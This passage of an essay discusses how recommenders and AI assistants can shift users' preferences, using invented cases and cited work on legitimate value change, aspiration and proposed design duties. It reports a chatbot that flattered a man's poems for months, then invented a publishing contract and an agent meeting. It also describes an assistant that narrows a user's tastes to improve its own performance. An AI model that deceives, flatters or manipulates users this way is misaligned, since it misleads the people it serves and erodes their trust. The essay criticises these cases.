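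Exposing people to unfamiliar things protects their chance of finding out what they like, which Della Lena and colleagues' model suggests they can otherwise lose. A small change in recommendations can be enough to help. In an invented example, the recommender puts the class at the top of Mara's screen on one evening in ten, which raises her chance of going that evening from 2% to 30%. Her chance of attending at least once in the ten evenings rises from 18% to 42%, and the other nine evenings are unchanged. The effect would be smaller if she had learned to ignore such suggestions. Exposure also means that people spend some evenings on things they don't enjoy, and somebody has to decide which of the many unfamiliar things to show them. An operator would probably choose from its own catalogue, which doesn't include evening classes.

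A designer can also limit how much influence a system builds up over any one person. This makes it easier for the person to ignore bad advice, but she loses some of the benefit of an adviser who knows her well.

### Legitimate change and aspiration

All these safeguards limit how much people change, or in what direction. The post on illegitimate value change looks instead at how a change comes about. It calls a change illegitimate if the person couldn't determine it for herself or correct its course. In its example, an AI assistant can, without bad intentions, improve its performance by narrowing someone's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries and is no longer curious about new dishes.

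By this test, a designer can object to what happened to Mara without claiming that series are worse than languages. But her case isn't clear-cut, because in one sense she could correct the recommender's course by deleting it on any evening, though she may not have noticed that anything needed correcting. The test also needs an exception for binding commitments such as having a child, for which it has to be enough that the person entered them freely and informed.

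Even an informed start is not always possible. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and what she values, so she can't fully judge them beforehand. Agnes Callard describes how people can still approach such changes rationally through what she calls aspiration, which means working towards a value they don't yet fully grasp. Suppose Mara had started the class with only a vague sense that speaking another language would matter to her. For the first two months she finds it tedious, and on any given evening she would rather watch a series.

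Suppose a woman studying a language would rather watch series, as she would have when she started, but wants to become someone who loves languages. An assistant that served either her current or her initial preferences would help her quit. To help her, it would have to take account of her wish to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such a wish only indirectly. They suggest extending it so that people can judge changes from one set of preferences to another, as well as what happens in their lives. A designer could then distinguish a person who wants to become someone who likes exercise from one who simply wants to rest.

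Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, worries that AI systems can cut aspiration short by turning a vague attraction into a finished plan before the person has had time to test it. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made up both the contract and the meeting. He took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation by train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou. The ambition may well have been his own, but the chatbot led him to prepare for a future it had invented.

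Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they face a life-changing decision as their own, knowing that they are giving up another life. They *convert* when something overrides their agency and moves them to new values. They *drift* when they slide into a new life by small steps without seeing where the steps lead, as Mara did. The terms describe how someone arrives at a life, and a life reached by drifting can still turn out well. Ji objects that AI can make drifting feel like opting, because the person keeps choosing from plenty of options.

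Ji proposes duties for companies and institutions rather than an objective for an AI to maximise. Systems should make clear what they can't predict about a life-changing choice. They should also fit people's circumstances, since bad career advice does more harm to someone with no money to start again and no one else to ask. When a path recommended by an AI goes wrong, institutions should repair some of the damage by keeping records of why the AI recommended it and helping people return to what they gave up.

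The duty to repair would help people whose options have already narrowed, while the other proposals only try to prevent narrowing. For Mara, it might mean a late place on the course abroad. It would be nearly impossible to prove that she missed the original place because of the recommender, since nobody can observe what she would have done without the recommender. A school could avoid that problem by offering late places to anyone who wanted one. Ji doesn't propose a way to measure whether people have become better at forming and revising their own aims, so it would be hard to check whether these duties worked.

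### People who prefer a narrow life

A retired man who fishes every day and wants nothing else would score badly on almost any measure of variety. If his phone keeps suggesting pottery and salsa, it is treating a good life as a problem, and if the suggestions work, they have themselves induced a preference shift, perhaps an unwelcome one. The same objection applies to Diana's trainer. Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her may be paternalistic, because she may have good reason to want to be left alone when she is tired.

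One reply is that no feed can be neutral. Something has to be at the top of the screen, and Kanwal and Tran argue that any design makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. On this view, if the operator already promotes series to increase viewing time, promoting the class now and then is no more of an intrusion. But even if Mara can't escape influence altogether, that doesn't give the operator the right to decide what would be good for her.

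A better reply is that people can ask for this kind of help themselves. Alice's assistant isn't being paternalistic when it first refuses to order fast food, because she told it to refuse. Refusing is harder to justify once she changes her mind. A compromise would be to let her cancel the instruction at any time, with effect from the next morning. She could then drop her plan after a lasting change of mind, but not because of a passing craving. Mara could likewise ask her recommender to mention the class every week until she told it to stop.

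Most people will never set up anything like this, so designers also need a default. The reason for exposing people to new options is that they might learn something, which suggests stopping when they have little left to learn. The fisherman has had sixty years to find out what he likes, so one suggestion a year would be plenty. Mara has never been to the class, so she could still learn a lot from a single visit. If she goes and decides it isn't for her, the recommender should stop suggesting it, even if her evenings are no more varied than before.

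This still leaves people who say they are content because a system has made them so. If Mara asks the recommender never to mention the class again, her year of using it may have produced that request, just as watching conspiracy theories made Bob want more of them. Ignoring her would be disrespectful, and the operator can't tell her case from the fisherman's by looking at what she watches. The operator could ask her once, describe how her evenings have changed since she joined, and then do as she says. This takes a contented person about a minute. To justify hiding series from her for her own good, the operator would need much stronger evidence that the recommender had changed her against her interests, which it is unlikely to have.
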